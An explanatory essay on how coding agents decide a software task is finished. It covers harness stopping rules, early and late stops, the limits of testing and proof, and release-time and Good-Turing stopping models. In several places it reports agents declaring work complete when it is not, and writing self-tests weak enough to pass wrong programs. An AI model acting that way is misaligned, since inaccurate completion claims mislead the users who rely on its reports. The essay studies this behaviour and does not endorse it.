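# Can coding agents judge when a software product is finished?

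## What it means for a coding agent to finish

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read files, write code and execute commands until it ends the run. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, tools and memory, carries out the commands the model requests, and holds the rules that start, continue or end the work. A user types a request, and the agent works for minutes or hours before returning a result with a message that the job is done. How far the user should trust that message depends on the job. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, and a developer can run a bug fix against tests, but no test can establish that a whole software product is complete and good enough.

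By late 2026, writing the code is often the easier part. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that open and merge pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), write internal libraries and increasingly take on engineering work that lasts several days, under human supervision. It cites a dataset of 456,000 agent-written pull requests from 61,000 repositories. Agents often get small repairs right on the first try. In *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026), agents tried to fix reported problems in existing projects. Among the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent's first edit to the source code was already correct 38% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

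*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 existing programs from scratch, and no model fully reproduced any of them. So ability still limits what agents can do on large jobs, or did for the models of spring 2026. But a current agent could probably write any single part of a modest web application on request. It is less clear whether the agent can tell when all the parts are present and good enough.

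### The agent loop

Anthropic illustrates the loop with a user who asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. On the first turn, the model requests a test run. The harness executes it and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the conversation. On the second turn, the model requests the contents of the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it tells the user that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because it requests no tool.

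The model only produces text, some of it in a format that the harness recognises as a tool request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same process in Codex. The harness appends each tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. The model relies on this growing record when it stops. When the record approaches its maximum length, the context window, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. On a long job, the model may therefore judge completeness against a summary of what the user asked for.

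Some harnesses require the model to submit explicitly. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes how mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness that many researchers use, ends the run when the model issues a command whose output begins with an agreed marker. If the model does not end the run itself, a limit on turns, money or time can end it. Anthropic says that without limits, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own, which is fine for a well-defined task but can take a long time on a request such as "improve this codebase".

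In practice, runs rarely end because they hit a limit. Yang and colleagues allowed each run 1,000 steps and six hours, and in 98.1% of 1,800 runs the agent submitted voluntarily. Cim and colleagues set tighter limits on much smaller tasks, and only 1% to 4% of their successful runs hit one. The model itself therefore normally decides when it is finished. GitHub's *The agent loop* calls the model "the decision-maker for when to stop" and adds that the Copilot harness makes no hidden calls to check for completion. Developers can add an outside check. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, for example, describes a script that must pass before the run may end.

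A loop can end without the model claiming that the task is complete. The model may stop because it has a question for the user, or because the user only wanted an answer. Copilot sends one signal whenever the loop ends and another only if the model explicitly declares the task complete. In Copilot's unattended mode, if the loop ends without that declaration, the harness inserts a message telling the model that it is not done until it has fully completed the task, then restarts the loop. The message also tells the model not to declare completion while steps remain or an error is unresolved. This discourages the model from stopping too soon, but it adds no new information about the state of the work, and the model still decides when to declare the task complete.

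### Four questions in one

Suppose a small club asks an agent, in one paragraph, to build a browser app for booking its two rooms. Members choose a room and a time, bookings must never clash, and the secretary can cancel a booking, after which the member who made it gets an email. An hour later, the agent reports that the app is finished. "Finished" can mean at least four things, and the app may be finished in some of these senses but not others.

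One meaning of "finished" is that the checks pass. Agents usually write and run their own tests, or self-tests, as they work. Suppose a self-test books the large room from ten to eleven, tries to book the same hour again, and confirms that the app refuses. The test passes, but if the code compares only starting times, the app will also accept a booking from half past ten to half past eleven. No test catches this, because the model that overlooked the case also wrote the tests. Tests can be even weaker. For example, any program that does not crash will pass a test that checks only that it exits without an error. When Yang and colleagues had an agent write tests for existing programs, an average of 18.5% of each program's tests passed on a trivially wrong substitute. A quality filter reduced this to 3.7%.

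Researchers get around the agent's blind spots by scoring its work with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. The club has no such tests, and even researchers' tests can misjudge a program. They cover a finite number of inputs, so a program can pass them all and still misbehave on others. They can also be too strict. Gorinova and colleagues point out that tests derived from one solution may reject another that fixes the same bug differently.

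"Finished" can also mean that the work meets the specification, the statement of what the software must do. If the agent wrote neither the cancellation email nor a test for it, every check passes but the app still falls short of the request. Anyone who compares the app with the club's paragraph line by line will find that gap. It is harder to settle points the paragraph doesn't cover, such as whether a member can book the small room every Tuesday until the summer, or who can see the names on the calendar. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the agent could settle such points by running the original program and watching what it did. The club has no program to run, only a secretary with a paper diary, so the agent must guess or end its run with a question.

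Finishing can also mean that the app serves the people it is for. LibreScrum's *Scrum Guide Expansion Pack*, a commentary on a widely used method of team software development, distinguishes "output done", a standard of quality for the thing delivered, from "outcome done", evidence that somebody benefited. A team can deliver exactly what the customer requested and still not produce the result the customer hoped for. For example, the club's app might match the paragraph exactly but require every member to create an account. Half of them might then keep telephoning the secretary, who would have to keep both the diary and the app up to date.

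The agent probably could not have observed this during its run. Gorinova and colleagues sort feedback by how quickly it arrives. Tests and compilers respond within seconds or minutes, reviews take minutes to hours, and incident reports and customer complaints take days or weeks. The slow signals are the closest to what people care about, but also the hardest to trace to one change. For the club, the slow signals all arrive after the agent has stopped, so the agent can only predict them. Its prediction has to cover more than features. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, counts speed, crashes, leaks of confidential data and hosting bills among the things that users and owners experience, and treats tidy code as important where it affects that experience.

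Finally, someone has to decide whether further work is worth its cost. The app could always have reminders, a waiting list or a nicer calendar. Cim and colleagues note that each extra step means another model call over a longer record. Each extra edit may also break something that worked. A club that pays for usage might sensibly prefer a plain app tonight to a better one at three times the price. It might even do without the cancellation email for now, if the secretary is happy to phone people. So it can be right to stop before the app meets the specification, or to continue after it does. The choice depends on the club's money and patience, and the agent has no information about either unless someone has supplied it.

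### Early stops and late stops

An agent can stop too early or too late. In an early stop, the agent ends the run while required work is missing, for example by submitting the booking app without the cancellation email. In a late stop, it keeps working after the result is correct. If the club later reports the overlapping bookings, the agent might fix the comparison in one edit and then take twenty more steps to rerun tests and read neighbouring files.

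In experiments, agents have both kept working after reaching a correct fix and submitted programs that were not finished. In the main comparisons by Cim and colleagues, 35% to 60% of the steps in the median successful run came after the first correct fix, depending on the model and the tasks. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the agents themselves decided when to submit almost every program, but none of the submissions passed all the hidden tests.

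The same agent might stop too early on one task and too late on another, because it cannot see whether its result is correct by a standard outside the run. It has only the evidence it gathers itself. After it repairs the overlap bug, nothing confirms that the repair is right, and there is always another test to run or file to inspect. When it leaves out the email feature, no error appears and no test fails, so every check the agent thinks of passes. On this account, the agent works for as long as it can find doubts to act on, and it finds many after a small repair but none about a feature it has forgotten. This explanation fits the results of both experiments, but neither tested it. The experiments also had no model in common, so they do not show a single agent making both errors, though nothing rules that out, even within one run. For example, an agent could spend forty steps polishing a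 calendar that already works and then submit the app without the email feature.

Neither label proves bad judgement. Cim and colleagues accept that some verification is necessary because the agent cannot see the benchmark's tests, and the extra steps look wasted only to someone who can see those tests. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, later edits broke it and the run ended with a wrong one. When an agent stops early, the stop alone does not show whether it thought the product was complete or ran out of ways to make progress and submitted what it had.

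### Agreeing beforehand what "done" means

People on human teams can also mean different things by "done". Mountain Goat Software, a training company, observes that one person may mean that the code exists, another that somebody has tested it, and a third that it is ready to release. Scrum, a method in which a small team works in fixed periods of a month or less called sprints, addresses this with a written definition of done. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) describes it as a formal statement of the quality measures that each usable addition to the product must meet. If the organisation has a standard definition, every team must follow it as a minimum; otherwise the team writes its own. Work that falls short cannot be released, or even shown at the review near the end of the sprint, and returns to the list of outstanding work.

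The practice fixes the meaning of "done" in advance, so a developer who is tired of a task can't lower the standard to get rid of it. For the club, a definition of done might require that the app works in a phone browser, refuses overlapping bookings, sends the cancellation email and passes its tests, and that the secretary has made and cancelled a booking herself. An agent could check nearly all of this list, but the last item needs the secretary. An item such as "easy to use" would again leave the developer or agent to decide what counts as finished.

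A definition of done does not settle when the whole product is complete, and Scrum never requires a team to declare that it is. The list of outstanding work changes as the team learns, and each sprint starts immediately after the last. A sprint normally ends on a set date, whether or not anyone thinks the work is complete. Schwaber and Sutherland make one person, the product owner, accountable for the product's value. The product owner orders the list and is the only person who may cancel a sprint. Evidence that the product is beneficial comes later, when people use it, and LibreScrum recommends choosing the measures in advance so that nobody picks flattering ones afterwards. A team thus spreads the decision that a product is finished over several people and many months. An agent given a one-paragraph request has no product owner or next sprint unless a person provides them, and it makes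 the whole decision when it stops calling tools.

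## Why no test can show that a software product is complete

If an agent had a completion test, a check that passes only when the product is finished, it would not need to judge whether the product was finished. It could run the check after every edit and stop at the first pass. Five arguments, nearly all of them older than coding agents, suggest that nobody can write such a check for a product like the club's booking app. One is mathematical, and the others concern how people test, plan and use things. Each applies more narrowly than its supporters sometimes claim.

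### Too many inputs to try

Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who looks only at inputs and outputs can therefore try only a tiny sample, which may miss whole classes of tricky cases.

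The example is dated, since a machine that does a billion multiplications a second could test all the pairs in about seven months, and a thousand such machines could do it in five hours. But the number of cases in a real program grows much faster than hardware speeds up. Suppose the club lets members book its two rooms by the hour, twelve hours a day. One week then has 168 slots, each free or taken, which makes about 4 × 10⁵⁰ possible calendars, not counting differences in who made each booking or in what order.

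Exhaustive testing does work for small enough pieces of a program. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on Dijkstra's remark, makes this point about functions with a finite set of inputs. The overlap check in the club's app is one such function. If bookings start and end on the quarter-hour within a single day, there are 4,656 possible bookings and about 22 million pairs of them. A computer can try every pair in seconds and compare the app's answer with that of a slow but obvious method, such as looking for a quarter-hour that both bookings contain. This test would have exposed the bug in the code that compared only starting times.

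Most of a product has too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers sample. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate how little a random sample can establish. If a fraction ε of all inputs triggers a bug, the chance that k independent random tests all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵏ. For a bug that affects one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. Testers who know where bugs are likely do better, as the paper acknowledges, but only for the kinds of bug they have in mind. Java's standard binary search had a bug for nearly a decade. It added two positions in a list, and the sum could exceed the largest value its integer type could hold, but nobody's test lists were long enough to trigger the error.

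This problem gets worse as programs grow. Dijkstra noted that if a program has N parts, each correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly pᴺ. With 300 parts that are each 99% likely to be correct, that chance is about 5%. The formula assumes the parts are independent, which they rarely are, but it shows why high confidence in each part can still leave little confidence in the whole program.

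A checker might read the code instead of sampling its behaviour, but this approach also has a limit. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property. The proof covers every such property that some programs have and others lack, but not properties of the program's text.

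Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program was a correct booking app. For any program A, we could write a new program that runs A and, if A finishes, then behaves as a correct booking app. The new program is correct exactly when A finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

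Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program anyone could write, but the club needs an answer about only one app. Rice himself noted that there would be special methods for particular functions. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", or to a developer who writes one program in a form that is easy to verify.

### Nobody may know the right output

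To test a program, somebody has to run it and know whether the output is right. Testers call a way to decide this a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist, described programs as "non-testable" when no oracle exists or when using one is too hard in practice. Such programs are common in scientific computing, where people often write a program because they don't know the answer.

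Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a function that takes a record of what testers did to a system and how it responded, and returns true or false. It need not cover every case. They call an imaginary oracle that is always right the ground truth, and say that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A real oracle can accept bad behaviour, which *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, or reject good behaviour, which it calls a false alarm. That article concludes that an oracle is best thought of as a fallible aid to a decision.

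The club's app could use oracles from several sources. A formal specification can supply one, such as the rule that no two bookings for the same room may overlap. Testers can also derive one from an earlier version of the program, or from a relation that must hold even when nobody knows the exact output. For example, making a booking and then cancelling it should leave the free hours as they were. Testers need no specification to recognise a crash as a fault, because a crash is nearly always wrong. A person has to check everything else. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles, dated 1978 to 2012, and only 56 dealt with the case where no automated oracle exists. Yet they write that people had to check the behaviour by hand in most industrial testing of the time.

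The oracle problem is a matter of degree. A tester can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one, and a partial oracle that catches half the faults is still useful. Barr and colleagues allow that a human oracle could be perfect if "correct" just means what that person accepts. On that view, the secretary is the club's completion test. But she is slow, she may change her mind, and the members may not agree with her. She would also first have to decide points that her diary never raised, such as repeated weekly bookings.

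### A specification is not the intention behind it

The club's app could match the written request and still disappoint its members, because the request may leave out something they care about or say something they did not mean.

*This tiny piece of math prevents perfect coding agents* (2026) gives the example of a program that assigns chores to three roommates. Nobody may do the same chore twice in a row, people with fewer past chores get priority, anyone with a recent chore gets a rest, and some people are unavailable on certain days. The program passed all 12 tests, but over a simulated nine weeks Alice did 28 chores, Bob 26 and Cara 9. Cara was unavailable from Monday to Wednesday, and the code sorted the available people by rest period first and by number of past chores second, so the rule meant to even out the workload only broke ties.

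Rice's theorem has little to do with this problem, although the essay cites it as the cause. The author found the imbalance by running the program for 63 days and counting each person's chores. A test for fairness would have taken only a few lines if someone had defined fairness, say as a difference of no more than five chores over nine weeks, but nobody had. Defining fairness would have required a choice. The essay treats 21 chores each as ideal, but Cara, who is away three days a week, might think she owes fewer.

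Ordinary requests leave many such choices open. In *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*, Timbs gives the example of a requirement that users be able to save their work. Someone has to decide whether a half-completed save may be kept, what happens offline, how long the program retries, and whose version to keep if two people edit the same thing. If the customer does not decide, whoever writes the code does. Timbs argues that anyone who could write a specification complete enough to leave no such choices open would already have done the hard part of the engineering.

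That seems about right for the booking app, but it is less convincing for a sorting routine, whose specification fits in a sentence while a fast implementation takes skill. An agent also won't necessarily do a bad job of filling the gap between specification and intention. Most people want roughly the same things from a booking calendar, and an agent that has learned from a great deal of software may guess most of them, though no one can confirm those guesses from the specification alone.

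### Problems with no stopping rule

The difficulties so far concern checking a finished product against a standard. A more radical argument is that some problems never have a settled standard. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) called such problems "wicked" and gave poverty, street crime and freeway routes as examples. It contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, where the solver can tell when the job is done.

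One of the ten properties they listed is that wicked problems have no stopping rule, meaning no test within the problem that shows a solution has been found. They reasoned that planners learn what the problem is by trying to solve it, and that nothing marks when planners understand it well enough. The consequences of a plan also keep spreading, with no natural end. So the planner can always do better. Work stops when time, money or patience runs out, and the planner says "That's good enough". A deadline is also a stopping rule, in the wider sense of any rule that decides when work ends, but meeting a deadline does not show that the work is complete.

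Product design is partly like this. Once the agent works on cancellations, it has to consider who may cancel whose booking, how late they may do so, and whether the room then goes to the next person who asked for it. The club's single paragraph covered none of these questions, and answering one tends to lead to another.

Other properties on the list fit software badly. Rittel and Webber held that every attempt at a wicked problem counts, because nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. A club can give the app to five members for a week and withdraw it if they hate it. Some things an app does are hard to undo, such as emailing every member or leaking their addresses, but most changes to a small app are easy to reverse. Wicked problems also involve large groups with opposed interests, while the members of one club mostly want the same thing. Rittel and Webber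 called their contrast between wicked and tame problems a "cartoon". The booking app lies between the two, closer to tame than a freeway is.

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973), published the same year, leaves room for this middle ground. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, listed six features that make a problem well structured. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a process that a machine could carry out to apply it. He also required that the basic steps take only a practicable amount of computation. An architect designing an original house has no definite criterion for testing a design at the outset. The client has mentioned a budget and a number of rooms, and nobody could list in advance every material and layout the architect might consider.

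Architects still finish houses, and Simon described how. The architect thinks of parts of the house, such as the structure and the heating, and each part brings its own requirements. For example, keeping the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is five below zero outside is a problem with a definite answer. The architect is nearly always working on a well-structured problem like this one, so Simon described the whole task as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". He found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments helped settle the final details, and each group of specialists, when consulted, added requirements that the others might have missed.

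Simon also identified two ways this method can fail, both familiar from coding agents. Solving a later part may violate a requirement that an earlier part had met, or a requirement may "simply remain dormant" because nothing brings it to mind. An agent that forgets the cancellation email fails in the second way.

Simon reached a different conclusion than Rittel and Webber did. He saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think that machines would need some unknown kind of process to solve the ill-structured ones. He thought the lack of a definite test made a problem harder for a machine, but not impossible. Whether a machine remembers enough of the requirements at the right moment is therefore a question to settle by measurement.

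### Software in use changes what people need

The last argument comes from Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of large programs at IBM and formulated laws of software evolution from the 1970s onwards. His first law is that a program people use for real work must keep changing or become steadily less satisfactory. This is partly because the world around the program changes. The program is also part of that world, so introducing it changes the work it was meant to support.

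Once the club's members can see the calendar on their phones, some may book the large room months ahead in case they need it. The club then needs a limit on advance bookings. The original request did not include one because there was no need for it when everyone had to telephone the secretary. Rittel and Webber gave an early example of a similar effect. Computerising an administrative process may make it cheaper and easier to run, but it also makes the organisation harder to restructure, because the software reinforces the existing pattern of work.

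Needs also change during development. Timbs describes how a team starts building one thing, finds that it makes another impossible, and changes its mind about the first. Dijkstra wrote in his 1969 paper *Structured programming* that any large program will exist in many versions during its life, so programmers should design a family of related programs.

This argument still allows a verdict of "finished", but the verdict stays true only for a limited time. The first version of the app can be good enough for this season even though the club will want something else next year. The argument also applies only to software embedded in people's activities. It does not apply to a sorting routine, for example, because the routine does not change what it means for a list to be in order.

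### What a machine-checked proof settles

Dijkstra responded to the limits of testing by looking inside the program instead of treating it as a black box. By 1969 several people had proved programs correct from their text alone, but he warned that the published examples were small and that the work required might grow very rapidly with program size.

A proof can cover more cases than anyone could test because it follows the structure of the program. A calendar is "clean" if no two bookings for the same room overlap, so an empty calendar is clean. If a developer proves that every operation the app offers keeps a clean calendar clean, then a calendar that starts empty stays clean after any sequence of operations. Two or three short arguments then cover all 4 × 10⁵⁰ calendars. Rice's theorem allows this because it only rules out a general method that decides the question for all programs. Here,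 somebody has found a proof for one program, and a machine only has to check its steps.

Proofs of this kind used to be rare, largely because they took experts so much time. Now a language model can propose a proof, read the checker's error message and try again, so a person no longer has to write the proof. The checker rejects any proof that does not hold, so the model's mistakes waste only computing time and no one has to read the proof.

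Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often two models could write a program and prove it correct. The tasks came from two benchmarks written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs whose small trusted core checks each proof step. Each task gave the model a formal specification of one function. The model wrote the function and, if the code passed the tests, had up to 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification, then up to 50 to prove that it did not. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved it correct for 15% of the 189 tasks in Verina, and GPT-5.1 did so for 19%. Each model did this for one of VeriBench's 153 tasks. Across the two models and benchmarks, 28% to 60% of the programs passed the tests but were proved neither correct nor incorrect.

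Newer models have since replaced both, so these shares probably understate what a current agent can prove. They also measure missing evidence, not faulty programs. Neither model proved any test-passing program wrong. The paper gives two possible explanations, that the programs were right or that the models could not find and prove a counterexample, and tentatively favours the first. So tests may have been a good guide to correctness on these small functions, even though they could not guarantee it.

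A proof establishes that code meets its specification on every input, given certain assumptions about the machine. But the specification may be incomplete, and the assumptions may be false. An app that refuses every booking satisfies the requirement that no two bookings ever overlap, so somebody has to notice that the specification must also require the app to accept a booking whenever the room is free. The faulty line in Java's binary search is correct arithmetic for ordinary whole numbers, so a proof that ignored the limited size of computer integers would not have revealed the fault. A proof about the club's app would also have to assume that the email service delivers the messages it receives.

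Specifications look more powerful than they are when they are written after a bug is known. Amrollahi and colleagues also took six real bugs from widely used projects and wrote formal specifications by hand. Each specification distinguished the buggy code from the later fix, which the project's own tests did not do. But the researchers already knew about the bugs. A developer who hadn't thought of the problem case might have left it out of the specification just as easily as out of the tests.

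If proofs were easier to produce, they would therefore remove much of the doubt about whether code meets its specification, and people would have more reason to worry about the specification itself. An agent could plausibly prove that the club's bookings never clash and that only the secretary can cancel them, but it could not prove that the app needed a cancellation email unless somebody had already asked for one.

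### People ship without a completion test too

These arguments apply to human developers as much as to agents. No team has a test that can show a spreadsheet program or an online shop is complete, but teams release them anyway. They test the risky parts, try the product themselves, ask a few customers, and then decide whether to release it. Some use statistical models to choose a release date. The planner in Rittel and Webber's paper exercises judgement in calling a plan good enough, and nothing in the paper implies that all such judgements are equally bad.

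Agents may still be able to judge completeness, even though no test can prove it. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but an agent could still be right about nineteen booking apps in twenty, which might be better than the developer the club could afford. The oracle problem and the gap between specification and intention make good judgement harder to achieve and to measure, particularly as competent judges may disagree about quality. Experiments are needed to find out how well agents judge.

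Human teams can question customers and learn more in the next sprint, but an agent working alone from a one-paragraph brief cannot. If the agent stops at the wrong moment, it may have judged poorly, or it may have lacked information that even a good judge would need.

### From a sorting routine to an open brief

How much an agent must judge varies greatly from task to task. It depends mostly on whether the agent can tell if any given output is right, and whether it can cover all the inputs or features that matter. The table ranks some typical tasks on this basis, from most to least checkable.

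| Task | What supplies the right answer | What stays open when every check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap check for one day's bookings | A simple definition, tried on every input | Whether the definition suits the club |
| Sorting routine | A short formal specification and a proof | Speed, and assumptions about the machine |
| Program that follows a published standard | A conformance suite, the standard's shared set of tests | Inputs the suite omits |
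| Copy of an existing program | The original program | Behaviour that nobody thought to try |
| Repair of a reported bug | The report and the project's existing tests | Related cases that the report does not mention |
| App built from a detailed written specification | People who read the specification | Ambiguities, and whatever the text leaves out |
| Product built from an open brief | Users, mostly after release | Which features and qualities the product needs |

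A sorting routine comes close to having a completion test. The output must be in order, and it must contain exactly the items that went in. The second condition is needed because a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first. A program can quickly check whether any single output meets both conditions, and a proof can show that the routine meets them for every input. If the user needs only a correct sort, the agent can stop once the proof is verified.

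The order of the next two rows is debatable. A conformance suite gives the agent a definite point at which to stop, because the people who maintain the standard have agreed on the tests, but it doesn't settle anything those tests leave out. An agent copying an existing program, as in the ProgramBench experiments, can run the original on any input to see how the copy should behave. That makes the original an almost ideal oracle, but the agent still has to decide when it has tried enough inputs, and by Rice's theorem no general method can establish that two programs always behave alike. The copy ranks lower here for that reason, though an agent that keeps testing the original may learn more than it would from any suite.

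Bug repairs fall between the easiest and hardest cases to judge because the rest of the project already exists. Its tests show whether a change has broken something that used to work, and the bug report describes at least one symptom that should disappear. A written specification for a new app gives the agent a longer list of requirements to check, but often no executable tests for them, and readers may interpret the same requirement differently. If the brief is open-ended, the agent has to write the list itself.

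Most real products mix these levels. The club's paragraph includes an overlap rule that an agent can test exhaustively and a cancellation email that it can check if it remembers to. The club also wants elderly members to be able to use the product, but the paragraph doesn't say so. An agent can move some requirements up the ranking by asking the secretary questions or by writing down its assumptions for her to approve, but it can't do this for a requirement that neither of them has thought of.

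## Deciding when to stop without a completion test

A team with no completion test still needs a basis for deciding when to release. One long-standing approach treats this as an economic decision, in which the team keeps working as long as it expects the next hour to save or earn more than it costs. The team does not have to prove that the product is complete, but it does have to estimate what another hour would find, what that hour would cost and what a missed fault would cost.

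### The release-time model

Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, credit Okumoto and Goel with the first solution, published in 1980. The model assumes that a program contains some number of faults, on average a, that unlimited testing would eventually find. Testers find faults in proportion to how many are left, so discoveries come quickly at first and then slow down. After T hours, the expected number found is

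m(T) = a(1 − e⁻ᵇᵀ)

where b is the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. A fault costs c₁ to fix before release and a larger amount, c₂, afterwards. Each hour of testing costs c₃. If users eventually run into every fault the testers missed, the expected total cost is

C(T) = c₁m(T) + c₂(a − m(T)) + c₃T

At time T, testing finds abe⁻ᵇᵀ faults per hour, the slope of m(T), and each one saves c₂ − c₁. Testing is worthwhile as long as those savings exceed c₃. The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

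(c₂ − c₁)abe⁻ᵇᵀ = c₃, which gives T* = (1/b) ln[(c₂ − c₁)ab/c₃]

If (c₂ − c₁)ab is less than c₃, even the first hour costs more than it saves, and the team should release at once.

Suppose a = 100, b = 0.05, a late fix costs 10 more than an early one, and an hour of testing costs 5. At the start, testers find about five faults an hour, so an hour of testing saves about 50. The best stopping time is 20 × ln 10, or about 46 hours. By then testers are finding about one fault every two hours, so an hour of testing saves about 5, the same as it costs. They have found about 90 faults, and about ten remain at release.

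The expected number of faults left at T* is c₃/[b(c₂ − c₁)], which does not depend on a. A program that started with 200 faults would need about 60 hours of testing, but the team should still release it with about ten faults left. If a late fix cost 100 more than an early one, the team should test a program that started with 100 faults for 92 hours and release it with about one left. Cutting the hourly cost of testing from 5 to 0.5 would have the same effect. An agent's hour may be much cheaper than a tester's, so when faults are expensive, it can be sensible for an agent to keep checking even if it seems to be stopping late. But making the client wait also has a cost. In *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), Dalal and Mallows count lost business opportunities among the costs of testing, and customer dissatisfaction among the costs of release.

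A team doesn't know the value of a in advance, but can estimate it as k/(1 − e⁻ᵇᵗ), where k is the number of faults found by time t. Putting that estimate into the condition above gives a rule that Dalal and Mallows derived by a different route in 1988: testing should stop as soon as [c₃/(c₂ − c₁)] × (eᵇᵗ − 1)/b is at least k. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a note on their paper, applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 faults, where finding a fault before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. Under the rule, testing stops after 82 days, with 989 faults found and an estimated 261 left, which is correct. But the simulated faults followed the model's assumptions, so the example shows that the arithmetic works, not that real software fits the model.

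Nagaraju and Fiondella tried the model on a published record of 397 faults, refitting it at regular intervals as a team would have to. The formula first recommended release at 30,500 units of testing time. Under their assumed costs, releasing then would have cost $2.32 million, about 21% more than releasing at about 79,400 units, the best choice in hindsight. Waiting 20 more intervals reduced the excess to about 5%. This is one data set, and they had to assume that it contained every fault in the program. Still, the result suggests that stopping at the first sign that further testing would cost more than it saves can be premature.

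The model also makes strong assumptions. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, list several, including that programmers fix each fault immediately and correctly, and that no fix introduces a new fault. But *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* says that fixing one bug often creates others, and coding agents have also broken correct fixes with later edits. Testing can also take years to reveal the total number of faults. In one of Huang and Lyu's data sets, from a military command system, programmers removed 136 faults during a 21-week test phase, but the count had reached 188 after three and a half years of testing.

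### The chance that the next test shows something new

A different method estimates how likely the next test is to reveal something new, without assuming that fault discovery follows a particular curve. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows the method from ecology, where researchers who collect insects in a rainforest want to know how many species they have missed. It applies the method to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer generates and runs millions of test inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each distinct behaviour, such as a path through the code, to a species.

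The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is f₁/n, where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in those tests. If 12 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the estimated chance is about 1.2%, or about one new behaviour in every 83 tests.

The estimate works because a test picked at random from the 1,000 has a 12 in 1,000 chance of showing a behaviour that none of the other 999 showed. This happens only when the test's behaviour is one of the 12 seen once. The next test has almost the same chance of showing a behaviour not seen in the first 1,000, provided that all the tests come from the same source. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has exposed an error so far, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next one will, since an error would be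 a new behaviour. This assumes that the tester can recognise an error, so the oracle problem remains.

Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million per input, or one every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the expected wait was about 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery wrongly suggested that new paths were becoming more frequent, because it was 18 minutes at 12 hours but only 31 seconds at 24 hours. An agent that stops because its last few checks found nothing new would rely on the same poor signal.

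Böhme also estimated the number of paths the fuzzer had yet to find as roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. At 12 hours, f₂ was 70, which implied about 1,430 unseen paths beyond the 4,944 already found. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the 12-hour estimate was too high by nearly a thousand paths.

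Many fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, so their inputs do not all come from the same source. In an experiment on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites later work showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) examines related estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach, and still treats their reliability as an open question. The figures are probably better than a guess, but there is little reason to think they are precise.

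### What both methods leave out

Both methods require the program to stay much the same while the agent gathers evidence. The release-time model allows for repairs but not for new features that bring new faults. The Good-Turing estimate is stricter. If an agent runs 1,000 tests and then rewrites the calendar, the results apply to the old calendar. The agent can rerun the tests, but at some point it has to stop editing and only test.

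The tests also have to resemble real use. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) argued for statistical testing based on how people use the software rather than how its code is structured. If the club's members mostly book evening slots on their phones, tests of morning bookings on a desktop computer are poor evidence about the failures members will meet. Böhme likewise limits the statistical claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

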